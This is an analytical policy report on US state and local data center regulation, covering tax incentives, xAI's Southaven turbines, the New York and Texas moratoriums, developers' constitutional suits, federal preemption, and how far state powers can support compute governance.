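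The mix of businesses in Bartik's studies could partly explain the gap. They cover factories, offices and many other businesses, most of which spend a smaller share of their money on taxable equipment. On the figures used above, the Texas exemption is worth about 4% of the cost of building and equipping a campus, and the company saves again each time it replaces its servers. Those savings could easily determine the choice between two sites with equally fast access to power, but probably not between sites that can open two years apart.

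The estimates also depend on what other states do. If 38 states offer a data center incentive, a state that withdraws its own becomes unusually expensive. If all 38 withdrew theirs, companies would have less reason to move, and the country might lose few data centers. JLARC's 90% estimate applies only to Virginia, not to national construction.

The evidence may also be biased, because companies that want an exemption have a strong incentive to tell an auditor that they would leave without it. They have less reason to leave once they have land, power and buildings in a state, so an exemption may do more to attract a company's first campus than to keep its next one there.

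Some companies do respond to taxes. Microsoft said in 2009 that it would move its Azure cloud service out of its data center in Quincy, Washington, because of a change in local tax law. The data center itself remained, and Microsoft expanded in Quincy after the legislature passed an exemption in 2010. Virginia created its tax break in 2008 for economically distressed counties, and the break attracted Microsoft to one of them. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?* reports that the state extended the exemption to every county in 2010, after losing an Apple project to North Carolina.

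These episodes involved ordinary cloud computing, when power was easier to get. The pauses in tax exemptions in Ohio, Illinois and Arizona should provide better evidence about AI data centers, because economists can compare later construction there with construction in similar states that kept their exemptions.

### One project, two states: xAI in Memphis and Southaven

The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that help power Colossus 2 in Memphis belong to MZX Tech, a subsidiary of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

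Authorities in Tennessee controlled the data center's building permits and water supply, and the Memphis utility and the federal Tennessee Valley Authority controlled how much power it could draw from the grid. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, permitted 15 turbines at xAI's first Memphis site, after environmental groups complained that the company had been running as many as 35 without permits. But the department could not regulate turbines in Mississippi, even if the wind carried their exhaust into Memphis.

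Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) did have that power. In July 2025 it told xAI that the Southaven turbines would not need permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). MDEQ considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

By December, xAI had installed 27 turbines there, according to a complaint the civil rights group NAACP (2026) later filed in federal court. They could generate at least 495 MW and emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By June 2026 the number had risen to 57, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

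Meanwhile, xAI applied for a permit to build a permanent plant. Tri-State Defender (2026) quotes a December email in which an MDEQ official told the EPA that "upper management" wanted the draft ready for public notice by January 15. *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (Mississippi Free Press) reports that the board voted unanimously in March to allow 41 permanent turbines, which would replace the first 27. MDEQ said the process took about seven months. If the first turbines had needed a similar permit, xAI would probably have had to wait until early 2026 to start installing them.

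Residents challenged both the temporary turbines and the permanent ones. On April 9, 2026, the NAACP and two local groups appealed the permit for the 41 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). Five days later, the NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech over the turbines already running. In May, after xAI added six more, the NAACP asked the court to order the company to stop using them.

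Federal law made this lawsuit possible despite the state's exemption. A state's plan under the Clean Air Act must be at least as strict as the federal template, and once the EPA approves the plan, it becomes enforceable in federal court, as Earthjustice explained in a brief for the NAACP. If the state and the EPA don't sue to enforce it, private citizens can.

Mississippi's governor and the federal government both sided with xAI in the Southaven lawsuit. Governor Tate Reeves asked the court to protect "vital state and national interests" and cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The Justice Department and a Defense Department official also wanted the case dismissed, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). xAI told a federal appeals court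 in October that the military was relying on its Grok model to choose targets in an ongoing conflict.

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown allowed the Justice Department to join the case but not to end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30, she rejected xAI's request to dismiss it. She found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of MDEQ's position, but that the court didn't have to accept that position and that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes.

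The NAACP wants pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. A campus the size of Colossus 2 costs about $47 billion by Epoch AI's estimates, so the smaller penalty would hardly matter to the company, but an order to switch off the turbines could.

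The case doesn't prove that xAI crossed the state line to escape stricter rules, because officials in Shelby County had also treated temporary turbines as exempt for up to a year. Mississippi did help xAI get power sooner, but only a federal court can settle whether its exemption was lawful.

### What happened after the pauses

The estimates of what the New York and Texas pauses stopped differ enormously, mostly because they count projects at different stages.

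Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the affected New York projects at $10 billion. For Texas, TechSpot's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (2026) gave the largest count, 1,800, while Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026) gave a count of up to 300, mostly data centers. Two other estimates measure electricity demand. Penrod's *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (2026) described the requests received by Oncor, a Texas utility, and Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reported a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF.

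| Estimate | Reported by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Bisnow | Planned development in New York |
| 1,800 projects | TechSpot | Texas projects said to be on hold |
| Up to 300 projects | Cobler | Texas projects due for an audit |
| Nearly 300 gigawatts | Penrod | Requests to Oncor, a Texas utility |
| 49.8 gigawatts | Patel | Texas demand that BloombergNEF thought could be delayed |

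None of these figures measures construction that stopped. BloombergNEF's comes closest to measuring serious projects. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF's 49.8 gigawatts was 20% of the national pipeline, which makes the whole pipeline about 249 gigawatts. That is about half of the 474 gigawatts of connection requests in Texas alone, so BloombergNEF must have left out many requests that it didn't expect to become data centers.

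BloombergNEF also estimated that the delay could cost these projects up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt across 49.8 gigawatts. That is less than 1% of Epoch AI's figure for the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt. It is also much less than the rent a finished campus would lose by sitting idle, presumably because most of the projects were far from opening. A developer would have little reason to give up a Texas site over a cost that small, since moving to another state could mean new land, new permits and a new place in line for power.

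The early reactions in Texas fit this. Patel (2026) reports in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that within a week, the developers Skybox and Mara were among a growing group of companies that had committed to Governor Abbott's standards. Executives at Sempra, Oncor's parent company, supported the pause and said the industry needed lasting solutions to public opposition. Promises and public statements are easy to make, but these suggest that the companies wanted to stay.

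Regulators and industry experts warned that holding up data centers and transmission lines could lead to rolling blackouts and leave other industries short of power (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ data center, transmission line pauses could be risky*). Texas regulators resumed reviewing environmental permits in November, about 15 weeks after Abbott paused grid connections and eight weeks after he paused the permits (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). That is too short a time to tell how companies would respond to a lasting ban.

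New York's pause is longer, but the state has few large AI data centers, so its experience may not apply to Texas or Ohio. The proposed Kenwood data center in Albany was one project that faced uncertainty, according to Ashley (2026) in *What does moratorium mean for future of Kenwood data center in Albany?*. On the day the governor signed the pause, Chu (2026) reported in *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers* that critics predicted it would drive jobs out of the state. That may still happen, but their prediction isn't evidence that any project has moved.

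The public record since the pauses includes projects that waited. It contains no confirmed case of a project moving because of a pause, and no clear case of a developer shrinking or cancelling one for that reason. Moves would be hard to spot because developers often apply in several states at once and keep the applications secret. A company could drop a New York site in favor of one in Pennsylvania without outsiders knowing that the two were alternatives.

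National totals don't settle the question either, because they can count a campus that opens a year late the same way as one that never gets built. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had delayed or cancelled, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, gave a figure twice as large for a single quarter.

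### Would the work just move next door?

Labor unions in Illinois made the clearest argument that restrictions move projects. When Governor Pritzker paused the state's tax incentives, Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, said the pause would send billions of dollars of investment and thousands of union jobs to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio. The group said the data centers would still be built, "just without Illinois workers," because those states "sit on the same electrical grid."

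Northern Illinois belongs to the PJM grid, as do most of Ohio and parts of Indiana and Kentucky. If a data center moved from the Chicago suburbs to Ohio, it would still compete for the same wholesale power, so Illinois households could pay higher prices without getting the jobs or the property tax. They would, however, avoid the data center's noise and water use, and any charges for local power lines that its own payments didn't cover.

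The prediction about jobs is weaker. Ohio had just paused its own tax breaks, which removed one of the three alternatives or at least made it less attractive. Under Pritzker's pause, companies kept the agreements they had signed before July 1 and could still ask local governments for tax relief. If Bartik or Georgia's auditors are closer to the truth than JLARC, most of the investment would come to Illinois without the state's incentive.

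### Do states compete, or do they copy each other?

One common view is that when each state makes its own rules, states compete for investment by loosening them, so strict states lose projects and eventually relent. Another is that one state's restrictions encourage other states to adopt their own. Events in 2025 and 2026 offer some support for both views.

| | States compete to loosen rules | Restrictions spread |
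|---|---|---|
| 2025 | West Virginia barred local limits on data centers; Mississippi exempted xAI's turbines; Utah and New Hampshire made private power supply easier | Loudoun and Henrico counties ended by-right approval; Texas gave utilities the power to disconnect new large customers; Ohio approved minimum bills |
| 2026 | Mississippi approved xAI's permanent plant; two state measures increased incentives | New York and Texas paused approvals; Ohio, Illinois and Arizona paused tax breaks; nine state measures reduced incentives |
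| Main weakness | Most new legislation points the other way | States may be reacting to the same problems, not to each other |

Mississippi is the best example of a state competing for data centers. It negotiates incentive packages for large projects and brings local governments into the talks early, according to *Which States Will Win the AI Race?*. Elon Musk praised the state's "insane execution speed", and Amazon has committed $25 billion to data centers there. Texas competed for projects by leaving its counties with little power to block them. A judge in Brazoria County said of a data center that residents opposed, "We cannot stop this project. We do not have the tools."

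But by 2026, far more states were considering restrictions. Lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July, according to Long and Webb. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that Maine's moratorium failed, but the state ended its tax incentives and set up a council to recommend statewide policies. Even in Loudoun County, which said in 2024 that it had no authority to impose a moratorium, the board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

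It is harder to show that one restriction caused another. Abbott acted only 20 days after New York's governor, but he cited Texas's own backlog of connection requests, and ERCOT had already planned to audit several projects. Electricity bills and local opposition were rising in many states at once, so some of these governments would probably have acted even if New York had not.

Elections may do more to spread restrictions than any one governor's example, because a politician in Ohio can notice which candidates lost without admiring New York's policy. Data Center Watch notes that candidates in several states have blamed their defeats on their support for data centers. After the November elections, analysts told CBS News (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026) that Democratic victories in several governors' races would probably slow construction.

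Competition among states could also return. States can make demands while companies need every site with power, and companies have been accepting those demands. If power became easier to get, or demand for AI computing fell, companies could be choosier, and a state with empty industrial land might bring back its tax break.

OpenAI announced campuses in the United Arab Emirates and Norway in 2025, before any state had paused approvals, so the pauses can't explain them. No company appears to have linked a new foreign site to the pauses since. Opponents of a national moratorium warn that the United States could lose ground to other countries, and Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey told reporters that a moratorium would mean handing AI over to China. That objection is stronger against a national pause than against New York's, because a company that can't build in New York can try 49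 other states before leaving the country.

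## What limits do the Constitution and federal law set on state and local rules?

A developer that can't get permission to build in one place can look for another site or sue, as several did in 2026. Their best argument is usually that state law already gave them a right to build when the rules changed. Federal constitutional claims are harder to win, because courts let governments restrict future land use for almost any plausible reason. Congress could probably override many state and local limits on data centers but hasn't, and a president can't do it alone.

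### When is it too late to change the rules?

States differ on when a developer gains a vested right to build despite later rule changes. In most, the developer must have obtained a valid permit and spent a substantial amount in good faith relying on it. Texas and New Jersey protect developers earlier, generally judging a project by the rules in force when the developer applied.

Prologis seems to have a good claim in Trenton, Ohio. It sued the city in federal court on November 12, 2026, arguing that the voters' new 25 MW limit can't undo permits it already held and had spent heavily on. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a city couldn't use a later zoning change to refuse a permit to an owner whose application met the rules when he filed it.

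The residents' best answer may be that the city should never have approved the project. Their lawyers asked Trenton on November 9 to revoke the project's zoning certificate, and Giella reports that the city was still reviewing the request a week later. The city says it will defend the lawsuit, but residents doubt that it wants to win. They have asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). Construction continues (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). If Prologis wins on vested rights alone, it can finish its project, but the 25 MW limit will still apply to later developers.

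DC Blox, an Atlanta company, has a harder case in Nashville because it never got a building permit. It bought a site beside the Nashville Zoo for $23 million in July 2026. More than 500,000 people signed a petition against the project, and the city council paused data center permits until December 1, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). At the end of July, the council adopted zoning rules that prohibit a data center on the site.

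DC Blox had filed its plans earlier that month. Nashville's zoning administrator first classified the building as an office and then as a warehouse for computers, and the old zoning allowed both. He concluded that Tennessee law required him to apply the rules in force when the company filed (Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026)).

The city's Board of Zoning Appeals overruled him on December 3 (Montesinos, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*, 2026). The zoo's representative had argued that only an issued building permit creates a vested right. DC Blox's lawyer replied that the company was "vested in a use" without one. The board's chair called the state law "weirdly written" but sided with the zoo (Focal News, *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*, 2026). DC Blox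 can appeal to a state court.

Judges have had trouble with this law too. In another Nashville dispute, a trial court held that two new zoning ordinances had given developers vested rights, but an appeals court found that it had misapplied the statute (Usman, in *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al*). The law is more helpful to a developer whose right has clearly vested, because a moratorium pauses the period of protection, according to *Development Moratorium*, MTAS's guide for Tennessee cities.

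### Due process and equal protection

Developers also rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states and cities from depriving anyone of property without due process of law or denying anyone the equal protection of the laws.

For a due process claim, a developer first has to identify the property it lost. A permit usually counts as property if officials must issue it to anyone who meets the standards, but not if they can refuse it at their discretion. So Loudoun County probably made such claims harder for future applicants when it ended by-right approval in 2025.

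A judge dismissed DC Blox's federal suit without prejudice, so the company could try again, partly because it was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). Accounts of the October ruling differ on how much of the suit was dismissed. Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* that the court "largely dismissed" it, while Byrom (2026) reported in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* that the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to explain them better. The case was due back in court on December 1.

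Even a developer with a clear property interest normally has to show that the rule has no rational basis. The Supreme Court has upheld zoning on roughly this standard since *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926). Noise, water use and electricity costs are plausible reasons to limit data centers, and the government doesn't have to prove that they were its real reasons.

Equal protection claims usually face the same test, but DC Blox may have a stronger claim than most. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for allegedly singling her out without a rational reason. DC Blox accuses Nashville of treating another pending data center application differently, according to Techstrong IT. Its complaint also cites comments by the mayor and a councilmember as evidence that they wanted to stop this particular project, the Nashville Banner reports. But DC Blox's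 site is next to a zoo, and if the other site isn't, that difference might justify the different treatment.

Developers sometimes win such cases. In 2005 a Tennessee appeals court held that Nashville ordinances restricting a waste company were unconstitutional. The company recovered its legal fees, but the trial court had refused it damages or an injunction because it had only a limited interest in the land.

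Courts treat restrictions imposed by voters similarly. In *Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio city's requirement for a public vote on zoning changes, so Grove City's new voting requirement would probably survive a federal due process challenge. State law can be a bigger obstacle. In September, the Ohio Supreme Court blocked a Wilmington ballot measure to restrict data centers (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*), although voters there were still able to reject four rezonings in November.

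### Takings and broken contracts

The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule that only limits how an owner can use land may count as a taking if it removes all the land's economic value. If some value remains, courts follow *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

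A ban on data centers rarely makes land worthless, because the owner can still farm it or build a warehouse. If a developer pays $23 million for a site and a ban reduces its resale value to $12 million, the developer would lose nearly half its money, but courts have rejected claims over bigger losses. In *Euclid*, the owner claimed that zoning had cut the value of its land by 75%, and it lost the case.

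Temporary bans are even harder to challenge as takings. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on development around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking, although it suggested that pauses longer than a year might deserve special skepticism. Data center moratoriums usually last a year, but a town that keeps extending one will find it harder to defend.

An indefinite ban is riskier. In a case about other land in Nashville, a trial judge dismissed a landowner's suit because the city hadn't made a "final decision" and might one day allow development. The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court revived the suit, according to Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the owner. That court also hears federal appeals from Ohio and Michigan, where developers have filed several of the data center suits.

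The Constitution also limits what a city can demand in return for a permit. Under *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), a condition that requires the developer to give up property has to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that this rule applies to conditions in legislation as well as to demands by individual officials. A city can therefore make a data center pay for the water main it needs. It would find it harder to justify a compulsory payment for child care, unless the developer had agreed to it in a voluntary contract.

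The Contract Clause bars states from passing laws that impair existing contracts, but courts allow even a substantial impairment if it is a reasonable way to serve a legitimate public purpose. *United States Trust v. New Jersey* (1977) established that courts should be more skeptical when a state saves money by breaking its own promise.

WilmerHale thinks takings and Contract Clause suits will probably need extraordinary facts to succeed, such as an outright ban on existing data centers. That may underestimate operators' chances when they have tax agreements. Virginia's data center operators have signed memorandums with the state, so they would have a serious argument if it repealed their tax exemption early. They would still have to show that the state had clearly promised not to change the tax. A state can close its exemption to new applicants without breaching any contract with them.

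### The other lawsuits

Nobody knows how many developers have sued. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) notes that data on federal cases is opaque, and identifies suits in Michigan, Ohio and Texas besides the one in Nashville. CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* reports a second Michigan suit. In New Jersey, developers had sued two townships by August, according to Hayes.

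| Place | What the developer is challenging | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Charter limit of 25 MW | Filed November 12; residents have asked to join |
| Nashville, Tennessee | Moratorium and new zoning rules | Dismissed at least in part in October; back in court in December |
| Urbana, Ohio | Refusal of a project by Thor Equities | Pending in August |
| Wixom, Michigan | Moratorium | Pending in August |
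| Gibraltar, Michigan | One-year moratorium | Filed by August |
| Andover Township, New Jersey | Ban, after the township had moved to allow a data center | Pending in August |
| Monroe Township, New Jersey | Township's action against data centers | Pending in August |
| Hill County, Texas | First countywide moratorium in the state | County dropped the ban |

Heatmap News reports that Thor Equities' lawyers at Vorys had advised clients in April that a constitutional challenge is more likely to succeed if a city restricts only data centers and lacks facts to justify singling them out, or if politics explains the restriction better than planning does. The lawyers have an interest in saying so, but their advice is consistent with the case law.

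A developer may not need to win in court to defeat a local rule. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that these suits are fairly cheap to bring and impose "a real cost on local governments to defend themselves." Hill County had even less reason to fight than most local governments, because Texas counties have little power over land use.

No developer appears to have sued over the statewide pauses in New York or Texas. Texas lifted its permit pause after eight weeks, before a lawsuit could have achieved much. A developer could still challenge New York's pause, probably by arguing that it exceeds the governor's power under state law. But a company may hesitate to sue an agency whose permits it will need later.

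### Rules that affect other states

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Courts infer this limit from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce.

The Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even if the pigs were raised in other states. Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms outside its borders. The Court upheld the law and declined to treat state laws with such effects as nearly always unconstitutional. Under an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices disagreed about this test, but six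 of the nine still supported using it in some form.

Most data center rules interfere with other states less than the pork law does. New York's pause applies to construction in New York and treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. WilmerHale suggests that a challenger could still argue that local restrictions collectively deter a national build-out and do little for residents. That would be difficult to prove, because a court would be reviewing one government's rule rather than all 300 moratoriums, and the company could usually build elsewhere.

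A state would have a much weaker legal case if it favored its own businesses, for example by exempting locally owned data centers or approving only those that served customers in the state.

### Conflicts with existing federal law

A federal statute can also displace a state rule, as the Federal Power Act does when it stops states from setting wholesale electricity prices. In the leading case, *Hughes v. Talen* (2016), Maryland had promised a new gas plant a fixed price for capacity that it sold through PJM's auction. If the auction paid $150 for a unit of capacity and the promised price was $200, for example, Maryland utilities had to pay the other $50. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement because it changed a price under FERC's authority.

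Minimum bills for data centers are retail terms, so they should survive a federal preemption challenge. A state could also subsidize a power plant for a data center, as long as the subsidy didn't depend on the plant selling in the wholesale auction. State rules on how large customers connect to transmission lines are less certain to survive, now that FERC has claimed exclusive authority over some of the connection studies.

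Equal protection and discrimination claims against higher electricity rates will depend mostly on evidence about costs. Courts already accept different rates for homes and factories. A data center would need to show that its rate had little to do with the cost of serving it.

Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars state and local rules that effectively prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has suggested that the section could apply to rules that prevent companies from building infrastructure. The FCC has also asked for comments on using the act against state AI regulation, according to WilmerHale.

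This argument is weak for most AI data centers. The act defines telecommunications as sending information unchanged, while an AI data center stores and transforms it. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that even broadband internet access isn't a telecommunications service under the act. The argument is stronger for a "carrier hotel", a building where networks connect and pass traffic to each other.

Foreign ownership laws face a stronger objection, because the Constitution leaves foreign policy mainly to the federal government. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. Florida's ban on supplying power to certain foreign-controlled data centers names seven countries, so a company could argue that Florida is running its own foreign policy.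 Florida would answer that it is protecting its electric grid, and courts could reasonably accept either argument.

WilmerHale also mentions a First Amendment argument, which it calls "creative", that banning data centers restricts the speech that passes through them. A zoning rule that applies regardless of what the computers process would be hard to attack as censorship.

### What a president can do without Congress

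An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can't cancel a state law by itself, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress. The usual precedent is *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills.

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 worked within these limits. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. It also directed White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws. The draft was supposed to leave alone state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except for generally applicable permitting reforms. A federal deadline for all large construction permits might count as such a reform and still override a state's pause on data centers.

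The exemption also covers only the draft law. A separate part of the order directs agencies to find federal money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank cited in The Regulatory Review, pointed out that this part has no exemption for data centers. A state could argue that a 25 MW limit isn't an AI law because it doesn't mention AI. It could also argue that agencies can impose only the funding conditions that Congress has authorized and made clear in advance.

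The task force can sue a state, but it needs a legal theory, and the ones described above mostly favor the states. Federal support for a company isn't decisive either. In the dispute over xAI's turbines in Mississippi, the court let the Justice Department join the case but did not let it end the case.

In March 2026 the administration published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which calls for faster construction of AI infrastructure and for Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to The Regulatory Review, the framework "arguably" leaves state data center laws untouched. In any case, it is only a recommendation, and Congress hasn't passed a law to carry it out.

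### Building on federal land

A president has more freedom on federal land. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for that land, and Congress has given agencies wide powers to lease it. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make suitable sites available for data centers. The Department of Energy then selected four of its properties, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee.

A county probably can't use zoning to keep a data center off federal land, but some state rules still apply there. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed the state couldn't decide what the land was for, but said it could impose environmental conditions. So a private data center on federal land would normally need the same air permit as its neighbors. If a state refused every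 such permit, as Texas briefly did, a court might decide the state was really banning a land use.

Federal land is also scarce in many of the places where developers want to build. The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada but less than 1% of New York. A data center on federal land would still need electricity, often from a state-regulated utility.

### What Congress could do

Supporters of state control can point to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court called land use regulation "perhaps the quintessential state activity". Supporters can also argue that the people who live beside a data center have to put up with its noise and traffic, and that they can vote out a county board more easily than they can change Congress.

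The argument for national power starts from the commerce clause. A data center in Abilene serves users in every state, and a restriction in one state can push demand onto a grid it shares with other states. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court let Congress regulate how coal mining companies used and restored private land, even though land use is traditionally a state matter. If Congress can regulate land use by coal mines, it can very likely regulate where large data centers are built.

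Congress can't order a city to approve a data center. Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) and earlier cases, it may regulate private companies and citizens but may not command states to make or enforce particular laws. Instead, it would have to give developers a federal right to build, perhaps with a permit from a federal agency, and override any state rule that interfered with that right.

The 1996 telecommunications law is a milder model. It leaves decisions about cell towers to local governments but requires them to decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal. They can't reject a tower over its radio emissions if it meets federal standards. A similar law for data centers could let towns keep their zoning but forbid indefinite pauses.

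On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and localities for 10 years from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models and systems. The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

The provision never mentioned data centers, so it is unclear whether it would have covered them. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that it would have. The bill defined an AI system to include any "hardware, tool, or utility" that operated at least partly using AI. It also protected state laws that streamlined zoning and permitting to help AI adoption, which suggests that the provision had something to do with buildings. The National Conference of State Legislatures gave Congress a similar warning at the time.

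The group was campaigning against Republicans who had voted for the bill, but its reading is plausible. Under that reading, West Virginia could have kept its ban on local limits while Trenton lost its 25 MW cap. But the bill spared generally applicable laws, and a building that houses AI doesn't necessarily "operate" using it. Courts also usually expect clear wording from Congress before concluding that it has displaced a traditional state power, and this wording wasn't clear. Private companies could have sued to enforce the bill, so judges would have had many chances to settle its meaning.

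By 2026 some members of Congress wanted to protect local control instead. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10119* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit preempting state and local siting powers over data centers on non-federal land. A Republican introduced it on August 20, and its latest recorded step is referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If enacted, it could stop an agency such as the FCC from stretching an old statute to cover data centers, but a later Congress could repeal it.

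Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican who had voted for the 2025 provision, proposed the Local Control Protection Act. It would restrict developers' ability to sue towns that reject data centers and deny developers federal tax incentives unless they sign a binding agreement to benefit the community. In June, Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* gave any of these bills a slim chance of passing. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire.

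## Can state data center law do what compute governance needs?

State data center law can meet some of the needs of compute governance. It already helps regulators find large data centers, and officials can use it to delay them, refuse them or attach conditions. Regulators learn much less from it about how the chips are used. States mostly regulate data centers by their electricity demand, while compute governance depends on knowing about chips, customers and training runs. California and New York have separate laws for the companies that train the largest models, but those laws put no duties on a company that only runs the building.

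### State powers and the three aims

Sastry and colleagues wanted regulators to see who is computing what, influence who gets computing power, and enforce limits. The table compares these aims with five state powers. "Now" marks what some states or localities already do, and "New law" what a legislature would probably have to authorize first.

| Power | Seeing | Allocating | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
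| Land | Now: boards review site plans. New law: applicants list chips and tenants | Now: localities cap or ban data centers by size. New law: public-interest computing gets easier approval | Now: localities stop unapproved construction. New law: a site can lose its permit if a tenant breaks AI rules |
| Environmental permits | Now: generator permits hint at a site's size. New law: applicants describe their computing | Now: New York exempts research from its pause. New law: safety research goes first | Now: agencies act on pollution. New law: AI safety becomes a ground for refusal |
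| Power | Now: utilities meter electricity. New law: they alert an AI regulator to unusual use | Now: tariffs favor customers who can pay and commit. New law: some AI uses connect first | Now: Texas can cut power in a grid emergency. New law: a court can order a cut over AI safety |
| Tax | Now: auditors check jobs and investment. New law: companies report chips and training runs | Now: exemptions make computing cheaper for large investors. New law: public-interest computing gets a bigger break | Now: states reclaim tax when companies break promises. New law: the promises cover AI |
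| Reporting | Now: operators report electricity, water and fuel. New law: they report chips, customers and training runs | Now: little effect. New law: the reports guide spending on public computing | Now: some states penalize missing reports. New law: penalties cover undeclared training |

Agencies generally can't fill these gaps, because they may use their powers only for the purposes set out in their statutes. An environmental agency can refuse an air permit if a data center's generators would emit too much. If it refused because it feared the tenant's next AI model would be dangerous, the developer would probably win in court. The legislature would have to make AI safety a ground for refusal, and the state would have to hire people who could assess it.

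States have even less control over how compute is allocated. New York's research exemption affects who can build a data center, but not who gets time on the chips. A state has more say over computing it pays for. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and New York already supports Empire AI. These programs help favored users but don't restrict anyone else.

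The most obvious enforcement tool for a state is the power supply. A legislature could let a court cut power to an operator that defied an AI safety order. But this could also take down hospital records stored in the same building, and it wouldn't affect a campus with its own gas turbines. The developer would probably have copies of the model elsewhere and could run it on another company's chips.

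Controlling where chips go after they leave the country is a federal job. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips need an export license. Ohio could require an operator to report removing 10,000 chips from a building, which might help federal export officials, but Ohio couldn't license the sale of those chips abroad. Only the federal government can impose one reporting rule on every data center in the country or make a treaty on AI computing.

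### Why megawatts don't measure training

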